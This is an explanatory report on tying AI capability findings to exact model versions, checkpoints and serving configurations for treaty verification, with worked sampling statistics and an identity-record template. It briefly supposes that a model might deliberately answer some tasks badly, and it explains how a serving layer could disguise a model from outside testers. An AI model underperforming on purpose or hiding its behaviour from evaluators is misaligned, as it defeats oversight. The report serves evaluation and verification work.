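# Establishing which model version and checkpoint an AI capability finding concerns

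## What a capability finding refers to

A capability finding is an expert body's conclusion that an AI model did or did not reach a defined level of ability, such as turning known software flaws into working attacks at least half the time. Developers already reach such conclusions about their own models before release, and government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute test some of the same models. An international agreement limiting dangerous capabilities would need somebody to make such findings about models whose owners may dislike the result.

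Suppose a testing body reports that a model has crossed an agreed threshold, and the government of the developer's country replies that the tested model is not the one in use. The reply may be evasive, but it may also be accurate, because a developer has many versions of a model under one public name and keeps changing the software around them. A test is evidence about the particular weights the testers ran, in a particular configuration, on a particular date. Extending the result to anything else requires a further argument.

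### From a training run to a public name

A language model is stored as a large set of numbers called weights. Together with the architecture (the plan of the calculation), the weights determine what the model computes. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and the developer saves copies at intervals, called checkpoints. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run it, so one training run produces many working models of differing ability.

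Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and declines certain requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, describes this order. The company tests several checkpoints during training. It bases its final judgement on the release candidate and on the trend in the checkpoints before it, so its findings about "Opus 5" draw partly on models that no customer uses.

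Anthropic calls these saved states "snapshots". OpenAI uses "snapshot" for a release with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which the company documents as fixed. The plain name gpt-4o is an alias, which OpenAI can point to a different snapshot without changing the name. "Checkpoint" is the safer word for weights saved during training, and "snapshot" for a release that a provider promises not to change.

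The provider combines a snapshot's weights with a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), tools such as web search, and filters that screen requests and answers. It also chooses the numerical precision, the sampling settings, the serving software and how long the model may reason before it answers. All of this makes up the configuration, and changing any part of it can change what the user gets.

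Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows that products with different names can share the same weights, and that requests made under one name can reach different weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Fable 5, which is on general release, has extra filters for fields such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 goes to a small group of vetted partners with the relevant filters lifted. When one of Fable 5's new filters is triggered in Anthropic's own apps, the request passes to a different model (at launch, Claude Opus 4.8), and the app notifies the user. Anyone who measured Fable 5's hacking skill through the app would therefore have mostly measured the weights of Opus 4.8. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic also recorded a change in how Fable 5's filters against helping others develop frontier models behave, though the product's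 name stayed the same. Anthropic disclosed this change, but outside testers cannot count on such disclosure.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again describes one model in two forms with different safeguards.

### Testing a model that does not refuse

When a model refuses a task, evaluators count the refusal as a failure, so the score understates what the model can do. They therefore often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which has had no refusal training. Anthropic tested both a helpful-only version and the fully trained version of Opus 5 to see whether the model could run a political influence campaign on its own. The fully trained version refused, which alone would have shown very little about the model's ability. The helpful-only version tried and fell well short.

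Switching off a model's filters is different from removing its refusal training, though people in a dispute may well confuse the two. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives results "without production safeguards" on two tests of attack-writing: 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Removing a filter doesn't change the weights. A model with refusal training and one without it have different weights, so whether they are "the same model" depends on how sameness is defined.

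Both practices are sensible, and I see no better way to measure an ability that a developer has trained a model to withhold. But they also give the government in the opening example its answer, because what was tested does differ from what the public uses.

Outsiders cannot tell from the answers alone which part of a served system accounts for a result. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a short proof. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its weights give each possible next token w a probability P(w). Serving software can change these to any other probabilities Q(w) that use only tokens the model could already produce, by adding log(Q(w)/P(w)) to the model's internal score for each token. The served probability is then proportional to P(w) × Q(w)/P(w), which is Q(w). A second model whose own weights yield Q without any adjustment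 would look identical from outside.

The proof shows that the adjustment is possible in principle but provides little evidence about practice. To apply it exactly, an operator would need to know Q in every context, which more or less means having the second model. Camargo also grants that timing measurements, access to token probabilities or inspection inside the company could expose such a layer. Still, if a served model scores lower than the tested one, the scores alone cannot settle a dispute over whether the developer changed the weights or put a layer in front of them.

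### Bound and unbound claims

Software security has dealt with a simpler form of this problem for decades. A public vulnerability record lists the affected versions of a program, and an audit of a device's built-in software cites a hash, a short value computed from the file that in practice changes if anyone alters the file. Readers can use these details to determine whether the program they have is the one the report concerned. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators of hosted AI have adopted the habit of citing names and versions without the mechanisms that let readers check what those citations refer to.

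Their account has three parts. An identifier i is whatever the report cites, such as a product name, version string or hash. A resolution r is the procedure that maps the identifier to a configuration, or to nothing, written ⊥. A context C is the range of times, places and users over which somebody wants to rely on the claim. The resolution is stable for i over C if every observation in C leads to the same configuration. A claim is bound if the resolution is stable and r(i) ≠ ⊥. Otherwise it is unbound, and no later party in C can reliably use the identifier to find the configuration that the evaluators tested.

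Stability thus depends on how someone wants to use the claim. Git, which most programmers use to store their code, has three comparable kinds of reference. A branch name moves forward with each new commit, a tag conventionally stays on one commit, and a commit hash can only refer to one commit. An alias behaves like a branch name. A dated snapshot is like a tag but weaker, because it fixes only the public name and the configuration behind it can still change. Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's own backend identifier changed even under dated names.

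In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and the company reversed it within four days. The model's label never changed, so researchers who had tested it a few days before could not know whether their results still applied. In late December 2025 reports emerged that xAI's Grok could produce sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings and a group of US state attorneys general demanded correction, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the remedy. The Grok case is closer to a treaty dispute because public authorities had to act on a version they could not identify.

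A capability finding can be true even if it isn't tied to a specific model version. Suppose a body tests whatever system answers under a public alias in January and publishes a score above the threshold. In April, the developer's experts run the same tasks through the same alias and score below it. The body may have made a mistake, the experts may have run the tasks differently, or the provider may have changed the system in between. Further queries to the April system can't establish which of these happened. The January finding may be correct, but a tribunal couldn't use it because nobody can now identify the system it describes. The government's answer that "the model in use is a different one" has the same weakness, because it is only as reliable as the government's ability to identify the model in use.

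Ristea and Mavroudis count hardware and serving code as part of a configuration, and say a reference fails when it leads to "materially different" configurations, but they give no test of what is material. Under a strict reading, a new type of processor could mean that every earlier finding about a hosted model no longer applies to it, while a loose reading could let a provider treat any change as immaterial. A treaty body would probably have to decide what is material for each capability, since a filter on biology questions matters a great deal to a finding about biology and hardly at all to one about software attacks.

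Naming a configuration is also not enough to recover it. A later party can use a recorded hash to show that the weights now in use are a different file from the one tested. But if the developer has deleted the tested file, no one can restore it from the hash for a second test.

### Soundness, identity and coverage

"You tested the wrong model" can express three objections, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that the test was unsound, for example because the tasks had leaked into the training data or the scoring was wrong. The second is about identity, that the testing body misdescribed what it ran. The third is about coverage. Here the government accepts both the test and the description, but denies that the result extends to the model its citizens use.

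The Astra results show how easily questions of soundness, identity and coverage are confused. OpenAI raised a concern about soundness, that the model might have seen old, published vulnerabilities in training, and ran new benchmarks in response. The tests ran without production safeguards, which is a fact about identity. Coverage is the question of whether the 100% score on ExploitBench is evidence about the Astra that paying customers use, or about a version released some months later, and a better benchmark would not answer it. OpenAI also warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones tested at launch, so two scores that OpenAI publishes under one model name in different documents may concern different versions.

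Ristea and Mavroudis's scheme can establish whether a system is the configuration that the evaluators tested. A successor or a copy is by definition a different configuration, so even a claim perfectly bound to the tested configuration doesn't establish whether the finding applies to it. This report covers both identity (whether a system is the one tested) and coverage (which other systems the finding applies to). It doesn't cover the soundness of the tests, which is a separate field.

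Governments already act on models by product name. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, a US directive in June 2026 required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a reported bypass of a safeguard. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. The reported bypass concerned a safeguard, which is part of the configuration, but the order covered two products that share weights and have different safeguards. Questions remained about the evidence behind the order and how anyone could review it.

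### The K-3 case

As of early December 2026, no AI treaty has a body to decide such disputes. The closest is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council member states. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reported that only the European Union had deposited one by September 2026. If the convention does enter into force, it would create a conference of its parties to interpret it and follow its application, but the conference would not have the powers of a court or a sanctioning authority.

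Later diplomacy has not filled the gap. On 21 November 2026 countries at the UN talks on autonomous weapons extended the talks by two years without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which is not a treaty, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an understanding between the two presidents that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the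 talks contains this understanding. The UN General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue in May 2027. Who may enforce any rules is still unsettled, according to Biometric Update.

The example here therefore has to be invented. In it, a treaty sets a capability threshold of 50% on 200 sealed tasks, which the treaty's expert body withholds from developers.

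In March the body tests K-3, a checkpoint without refusal training. K-3 solves 116 of the 200 tasks, or 58%.

In May the company that made K-3 releases K-4, which it has trained further and serves with filters. K-4 solves 82 tasks, or 41%.

In July another firm publishes the weights of a model for anyone to download. The firm made the model by distillation, training it on K-3's outputs so that it acquired some of K-3's abilities. The model solves 94 tasks, or 47%.

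## How much versions of one model differ in measured capability

In the K-3 case, K-3's score differs from K-4's by 17 percentage points and from the distilled model's by 11. Versions of a single model can differ by that much. Evaluators have produced larger gaps with the same weights by changing the software around a model or the amount of reasoning it may do, and chance alone can account for several points on a test of a few hundred tasks. A gap in scores is therefore weak evidence of a gap in ability until someone has established whether the weights, the software or the amount of reasoning changed, and how many tasks each score is based on.

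### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the first checkpoint finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

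AISI concluded that its estimates of frontier capability can change meaningfully with later iterations of one model. On "The Last Ones" alone, though, ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to separate the two. The earlier checkpoint succeeded three times and the later one six. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.37. If the checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this wide would appear in more than a third of comparisons with nine successes in 20 attempts.

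"Cooling Tower" adds some evidence. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts at it and failed them all, pooling the two simulations gives 3 successes in 20 against 9 in 20, and p falls to about 0.08, though pooling two different tasks is crude. AISI's view that the newer checkpoint is stronger is probably right, but a party to a dispute could fairly say that these runs don't prove it. If the true success rates on "The Last Ones" were 30% and 60%, testers would need between 40 and 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so this would be expensive. Comparing the number of steps completed, instead of only whether the model finished, would give more information per attempt.

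OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, so the observed gap between two checkpoints of one model was as wide as the gap between the newer checkpoint and a rival company's model.

### Previews and released models

Two models that OpenAI called o3 differed more. In December 2024 the nonprofit ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the model has to infer a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7% within the compute limit of the public leaderboard and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

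On the hidden test set of 100 tasks, the drop from 76% to 53% is about 3.5 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, accepted images as well as text, was tuned for chat and product use, and had less compute available when answering. The preview's training had also included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while OpenAI had not trained the released model on it directly. Nobody outside the company can divide the 23 points among these causes. Both scores were accurate, but someone who wrote in May 2025 that "o3 scores 76% on ARC-AGI-1" would have been describing a model that no customer could use.

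Scores for the same two models were also disputed on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In its December demonstration, OpenAI reported a score slightly above 25% for o3, when other models scored less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, published a score of about 10% for the released model, according to *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025). OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said in December that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings". Dataconomy (2025) reported that OpenAI's published results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's.

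Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists further possible explanations for the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the code that lets a model call tools and work over many turns), more compute, or different problems, since its set may have had 180 problems while Epoch's had 290. The gap would be about four standard errors if the two sets were equally hard, but it is unknown whether they were. Both scores also predate a major update to the test in June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

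In April 2025, Meta entered an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. This version reached second place with a rating of 1417. When LMArena added the weights that Meta had released to the public, they ranked around 32nd. The votes measure what people like to read and only loosely what a model can do, so the drop can't be used to judge Maverick's capability, but it does show how much a developer's choice of version can change a public result under one product name.

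### The test harness

A test harness is the software that gives a model tasks, passes its actions to the test environment and controls what the model can remember between turns. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, using two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

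The two harnesses differ in memory. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The better run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

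OpenAI had already seen this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did badly on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reports that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled the model's scores. In one game, no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own harness.

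In the introduction to Astra's launch page, OpenAI gives only the 99.9% figure. News outlets then compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW acknowledged doing so. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, but about 37 points of the gap that readers saw came from the harness.

Coding tests show smaller effects of the same kind. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It also observed that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. If that holds generally, the choice of scaffold affects a distilled model close to a threshold more than the stronger model it came from.

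The computer that runs a test can also affect the result. Anthropic traced a discrepancy in its scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, to memory limits. Its set-up killed a task's container (the sealed environment in which the model works) as soon as memory use passed the specified amount, while the public leaderboard's system allowed brief spikes. The same model with the same prompts could therefore fail a task on one system because of a brief memory spike and pass it elsewhere.

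### Reasoning budget

Most current models can reason for longer or shorter periods before they answer, and reasoning for longer usually helps. ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o4-mini alongside the released o3 on ARC-AGI-1, and o4-mini scored 21% at the low reasoning setting and just over 40% at medium. The released o3 scored 12 points higher at medium than at low, but on 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance if the two runs are treated as independent samples.

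A token cap can determine whether a model appears to have an ability. In one part of its cyber testing, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. Without the cap, success rates across the whole set were so high that AISI could no longer calculate the length of task the models could handle.

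Evaluators also revise their token budgets as models improve. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the budget on FrontierMath tenfold because models kept reaching the old limit. It gave the benchmark a new version number and reran only some recent models. Comparing scores from before and after that date mixes a change of model with a change of budget, even though the benchmark has the same name.

A treaty body has to choose a test budget, and any choice favours somebody. A tight cap makes testing cheap and findings comparable, but a developer can pass with a model that would cross the threshold given more time. A generous cap better reflects what a determined user could get from the model, but on some tasks performance keeps rising up to the largest budget anyone has tried, so there is no natural place to set the cap.

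### System prompts and numerical precision

Published measurements of these two layers mostly show smaller effects on capability scores. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil and colleagues (2025) gave six models the kind of persona instructions that system prompts often contain, then asked them difficult multiple-choice questions. Telling a model it was an expert generally made no significant difference, but telling it that it was a layperson or a small child generally lowered its accuracy. This makes sense because an instruction can easily stop a model from using knowledge it has but cannot supply knowledge that its weights lack.

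Precision is the number of bits the serving software uses for each weight. Providers often reduce it from 16 bits to 8 or 4, a process called quantization, to save memory and money. Kurtic and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran more than 500,000 evaluations on the Llama 3.1 models. One common 8-bit format lost essentially nothing, another lost 1 to 3% when carefully tuned, and 4-bit weights did better than expected. A loss of that size wouldn't explain the 17 points between K-3 and K-4, but a provider may quantize less carefully than these researchers did and lose more.

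### Serving faults

GLM-4.6 is an open-weight model, so any company can download and host it. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 through 15 hosting companies, using the same science questions from a test called GPQA Diamond. The model scored about 80% at the best host and below 40% at two others. Each question has four options, so guessing would yield about 25%. All 15 companies offered the model under the same name. Epoch AI considers bugs and instability at such providers the biggest source of errors in evaluations, particularly for new models.

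Faults also happen at the developer. In September 2025 Anthropic published a post-mortem on three overlapping faults from August and early September. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. A second fault occasionally put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler bug that could make a server discard the most probable next word. The weights and model names stayed the same, and Anthropic admitted that its own evaluations had missed the decline users were complaining about. The post-mortem gives shares of requests but no benchmark scores, so the size of the decline in benchmark points is unknown.

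Some faults are easier to see because the model returns nothing, and the evaluator has to decide how to count the missing answer. When Epoch AI tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, 21 of 290 problems still failed after at least ten retries. Epoch marked these problems, 7% of the test, as wrong, and the model scored 10%. A later rerun had no such failures. With Grok 4, 8 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier ran into network errors or timeouts. It solved one problem, for a score of 2%. It could have scored as high as 19% without the errors, though that would have required solving all eight affected problems, which is very unlikely.

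Leaving missing answers out of the score also distorts it. At high reasoning, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks and got 82% of those right, or about 30% of all 100. ARC Prize noticed that the model was more likely to solve the tasks it answered first, which inflated the 82%, and kept the result off its leaderboard.

Faults of this kind nearly always lower a score. If a model crosses a threshold on unreliable servers, that result still holds, provided the testers counted missing answers as failures. A score just below the threshold is more doubtful, because the model might have crossed it on reliable servers.

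However, when Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for models released between 2023 and 2025 with scores from its own controlled runs, most agreed closely. GPQA consists of short questions that need no tools, which leaves few parts of the test setup where two careful testers could differ. The big discrepancies come from unusual compute settings, third-party hosting and long tasks with tools, which a treaty body will use when it tests for hacking ability.

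### Changed behaviour and changed ability

The best-known claim that a model had deteriorated under an unchanged name dates from July 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. The March version correctly judged whether a number was prime 97.6% of the time, and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these results as proof that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse.

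Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied within days, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that the results showed a change in behaviour but did not establish a loss of ability. Every number in the first version of the prime test was prime. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", but neither actually did the calculation. With composite numbers in the test, the ranking would have reversed. The June model had also begun to wrap its code in formatting marks meant for display, which the programming test counted as a failure without checking whether the code inside was correct.

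Narayanan and Kapoor use "ability" to mean something a model can do given the right prompt or a little further training. Behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. A model that solves a task whose answer wasn't in its training data has the ability to solve it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or just not have shown it on that occasion. A low score is therefore compatible with high ability. They also pointed out that changed behaviour harms users whatever its cause, because prompts that used to work stop working.

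Filters and refusal training lower scores by changing how a model behaves, without removing the underlying capability. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without the filter, and can often undo refusal training at little cost by training the model further. So when a served model scores below the threshold because it refuses, the score shows that the safeguard worked on those tasks. The refusals count in the developer's favour if the treaty limits what the public can obtain from a product, but they are nearly irrelevant if it limits what anyone holding the weights could do.

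A low score is always consistent with some hidden ability, so "it only behaves differently" can become an excuse for any result. Testers can partly check this explanation against the test log. K-4 solved 82 tasks and K-3 solved 116. If K-4's weights could also solve 116, and filters and refusals account for the whole difference, then at least 34 of K-4's failures must be blocked or refused attempts. The number should be closer to 59 if the filter blocks tasks regardless of difficulty, because some of the blocked tasks would be ones K-4 would have failed anyway. If the log contained only ten refusals, that would rule out this explanation for most of the gap. It would not rule out the possibility that K-4 answers every question but deliberately answers some badly. To test that, the testers would need a version of K-4 without refusal training.

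### Sampling error in the K-3 case

If a model solves a share p of n tasks, and the tasks are a fair sample of a larger pool, an approximate 95% interval for its success rate on that pool is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For K-3, p is 0.58 and n is 200, so the interval is 58% plus or minus 6.8 points.

| Model | Tasks solved | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-3 | 116 of 200 | 58% | 51–65% |
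| K-4 | 82 of 200 | 41% | 34–48% |
| Distilled model | 94 of 200 | 47% | 40–54% |

K-3's interval is entirely above the 50% threshold, and K-4's is entirely below it. The distilled model's interval includes the threshold, so its 47% result doesn't show whether the model is above or below it. If K-3 had failed just three more tasks, its interval would have included 50% too.

Two models' intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is real, so comparing them needs a separate calculation. The standard error of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is about 5 points for each pair here. K-3 and K-4 differ by 17 points, with an interval of 7 to 27, so chance is not a credible explanation. K-3 and the distilled model differ by 11 points, with an interval of about 1 to 21 and p of about 0.03. That difference is significant at the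 usual 5% level, but not after correcting for three comparisons. The 6-point difference between K-4 and the distilled model is well within sampling error.

The body can do better than this if all three models attempted the same 200 tasks and it kept the result for each one. It can then compare two models using only the tasks that exactly one of them solved. K-3 solved 22 more tasks than the distilled model. If K-3 alone solved 61 tasks and the distilled model alone solved 39, p stays at about 0.03. If those counts were 41 and 19, p falls to about 0.005. The models' total scores are the same in both cases, so a finding that reports only the totals leaves out evidence the body already has.

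None of these intervals accounts for differences in configuration. If a serving fault had made the distilled model lose 7% of its tasks, as happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro on FrontierMath, it would have lost 14 tasks, and it needed only six more to reach 50%. The calculations also cannot show whether the 17-point difference between K-3 and K-4 came from further training, refusals or filters.

The uncertainty also depends on how the treaty words the threshold. If the threshold refers only to success on these 200 tasks, the choice of tasks is not a source of error. The only uncertainty is how much a model's result varies between runs, which the body can reduce by repeating the test. If the 200 tasks stand in for a wider ability, repetition helps much less and the body needs new tasks. For a model with a true success rate of 47%, it would need more than 1,000 tasks, over five times the sealed set,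 before a typical result could exclude 50%.

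## Recording exactly what was tested

Readers could explain Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 only because ARC Prize had published which harness produced each one. An expert body has to preserve the same kind of information about its own tests in an identity record, a written description of the weights and configuration it tested. The body should fill in the record during the test, because some entries cannot be recovered later.

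### Fields and the disputes they prevent

The fields below run from the weights outwards to the circumstances of the test.

| Field | What the body writes down | Dispute if the entry is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weight hash | A hash of every weight file | The developer later produces a weaker file and claims that the body tested that one |
| Parent checkpoint | The checkpoint from which training continued | The parties disagree about whether a later model descends from the tested one |
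| Training stage | Pre-trained only, helpful-only or fully trained | Nobody can tell whether a low score reflects refusal training |
| Tokenizer | The file that splits text into tokens, with its hash | A retest fails, and one side blames a mismatched tokenizer |
| Precision | The number format and bits per weight | One side blames quantization for a lower score in a retest |
| Adapters | Any small add-on sets of weights loaded with the main ones | The main files match, but an adapter supplied the ability |
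| System prompt | The full text | One side claims that the instructions coached or restrained the model |
| Tools | The harness, the tools and any internet access | One side credits the result to the tools |
| Filters | Which filters were on, and their versions | Blocked attempts look like inability |
| Reasoning budget | The reasoning setting and the limits on tokens and time | The developer's retest under a tighter limit yields a lower score |
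| Sampling settings | The randomness setting ("temperature") and attempts per task | One side compares a best-of-five score with single attempts |
| Serving software | Its name and version, and the hardware | Nobody can rule out a bug |
| Access route | The body's machine, the developer's API, a cloud host or a chat app | A host's own filter or an older version may explain the result |
| Dates | Start and end of the test, and when the developer saved the weights | An update may have come before or after the test |
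| Source of each entry | Who supplied it and whether the body checked it | A developer's claim passes for the body's own observation |

Small versions of these disputes already appear in developers' own reports. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 compares the model's hacking ability with that of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable on most of the tests without safeguards, but the two performed about equally with them. If the filters field were blank, a party could use these results to argue either that the new model was more capable or that it wasn't. In June 2026 Anthropic also corrected a token limit in that card from one million to unlimited. Anyone who had tried to reproduce the score under the published limit could fairly have called the score wrong.

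The access route matters because it can change how the same model behaves. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat site, than through the API without a system prompt, because the site's system prompt contains safety instructions. The route also affects how long the model can be retested. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later.

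Errors about which model did what are common enough that the record also needs a log of corrections. One day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic corrected two mistyped model names and removed a quotation that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. In another case, Anthropic published correct results for one coding test in August 2025 but left incorrect ones in its original Claude 4 card until September, so for four weeks a reader could have unknowingly cited the wrong results.

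### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria and concerns the quality of the report, not the quality of the test. Criterion 3(i), on the version tested, has four parts:

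- **3(i)A:** The developer specifies which tested instances were identical to the final or deployed model, or makes clear that none was.
- **3(i)B:** If the developer tested other instances, it specifies which had the full set of deployment safeguards and which had a reduced or minimal set.
- **3(i)C:** If an evaluation did not include the final model, the developer estimates how far at least one tested instance differs from it in capability.
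- **3(i)D:** The developer labels the instances in each evaluation clearly and consistently.

Parts A and B make up the minimum, and full compliance also requires C and D.

Part C bears most directly on a treaty dispute, because it requires the developer to describe the capability gap between the tested model and the one in use. It is also the weakest part. No established method exists for estimating this gap, so McCaslin and colleagues accept a comparison on one benchmark, an account of how the training differed, or a short written description. A developer could comply by writing that the released model is "slightly more capable". A treaty body would need a numerical estimate with an uncertainty interval, and the previous section's calculations suggest that this takes hundreds of tasks.

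The version without safeguards does not always score highest, which is another reason for Part B. In two chemical and biological tests, OpenAI's o1 scored higher with its safeguards than without them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the extra training that makes a model helpful-only may damage its performance, so they want developers to test both versions.

The sample wording describes an invented model, "Apex 2.7", with one version from before its safeguards were added and one from after. Each has a timestamp to the second, and the text identifies the later one as the public release. This is far more precise than most product names, but only the developer can look up which file a timestamp refers to. A hash would let anyone who has the file check it. The sample also mixes date formats, with the day first in 15/12/2024 and the month first in 1/20/2025, so the earlier version's date,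 1/11/2024, could be 1 November or 11 January. A treaty body should write out the month and give the time zone.

Some entries, such as the exact method of getting past a safeguard, are too sensitive to publish. For these, STREAM lets a developer give the details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include that party's statement in the report. An expert body could similarly put sensitive entries in a sealed annex to a public record, provided the tribunal can open the annex.

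### What providers publish now

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders can already connect a published safety evaluation with the model a company serves. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about topics such as version names, change logs and safety evaluations. They applied it to nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. The average score was 44% of the maximum.

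One person did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar evidence had led to similar scores, but did not score the companies independently. The totals are therefore less reliable than they look, and small differences between companies mean little. The zeros are more reliable, because the researchers tried to disprove each one by searching documentation and archived pages for counterexamples.

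All nine companies put some kind of version identifier in their model names, and seven publish numerical safety results. Five document a way to request a fixed snapshot, and two publish which snapshot each alias currently points to. Only Anthropic names the snapshot it evaluated, and Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit. No company gives outsiders a way to link an API response to the evaluation of the model that produced it. The API returns a model name, but the company supplies that name, and nothing public shows that the weights, system prompt and filters behind it match those in the evaluation.

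A low score means that the researchers found no public evidence, so the company may still keep excellent internal records. A treaty body with powers of inspection could demand any such records. A body with only a customer's access would be much worse off, and might not even be allowed to test the models, because six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use in ways that could cover such testing.

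OpenAI's GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample. Its forty-page system card gives safety scores by category for several variants, gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main among them. API customers can request a dated snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not identify which dated snapshot, if any, produced the scores. An auditor who queries the August snapshot therefore has to guess that the scores concern the same model. The guess may well be right, but it would be a poor basis for a finding against a government that denied it.

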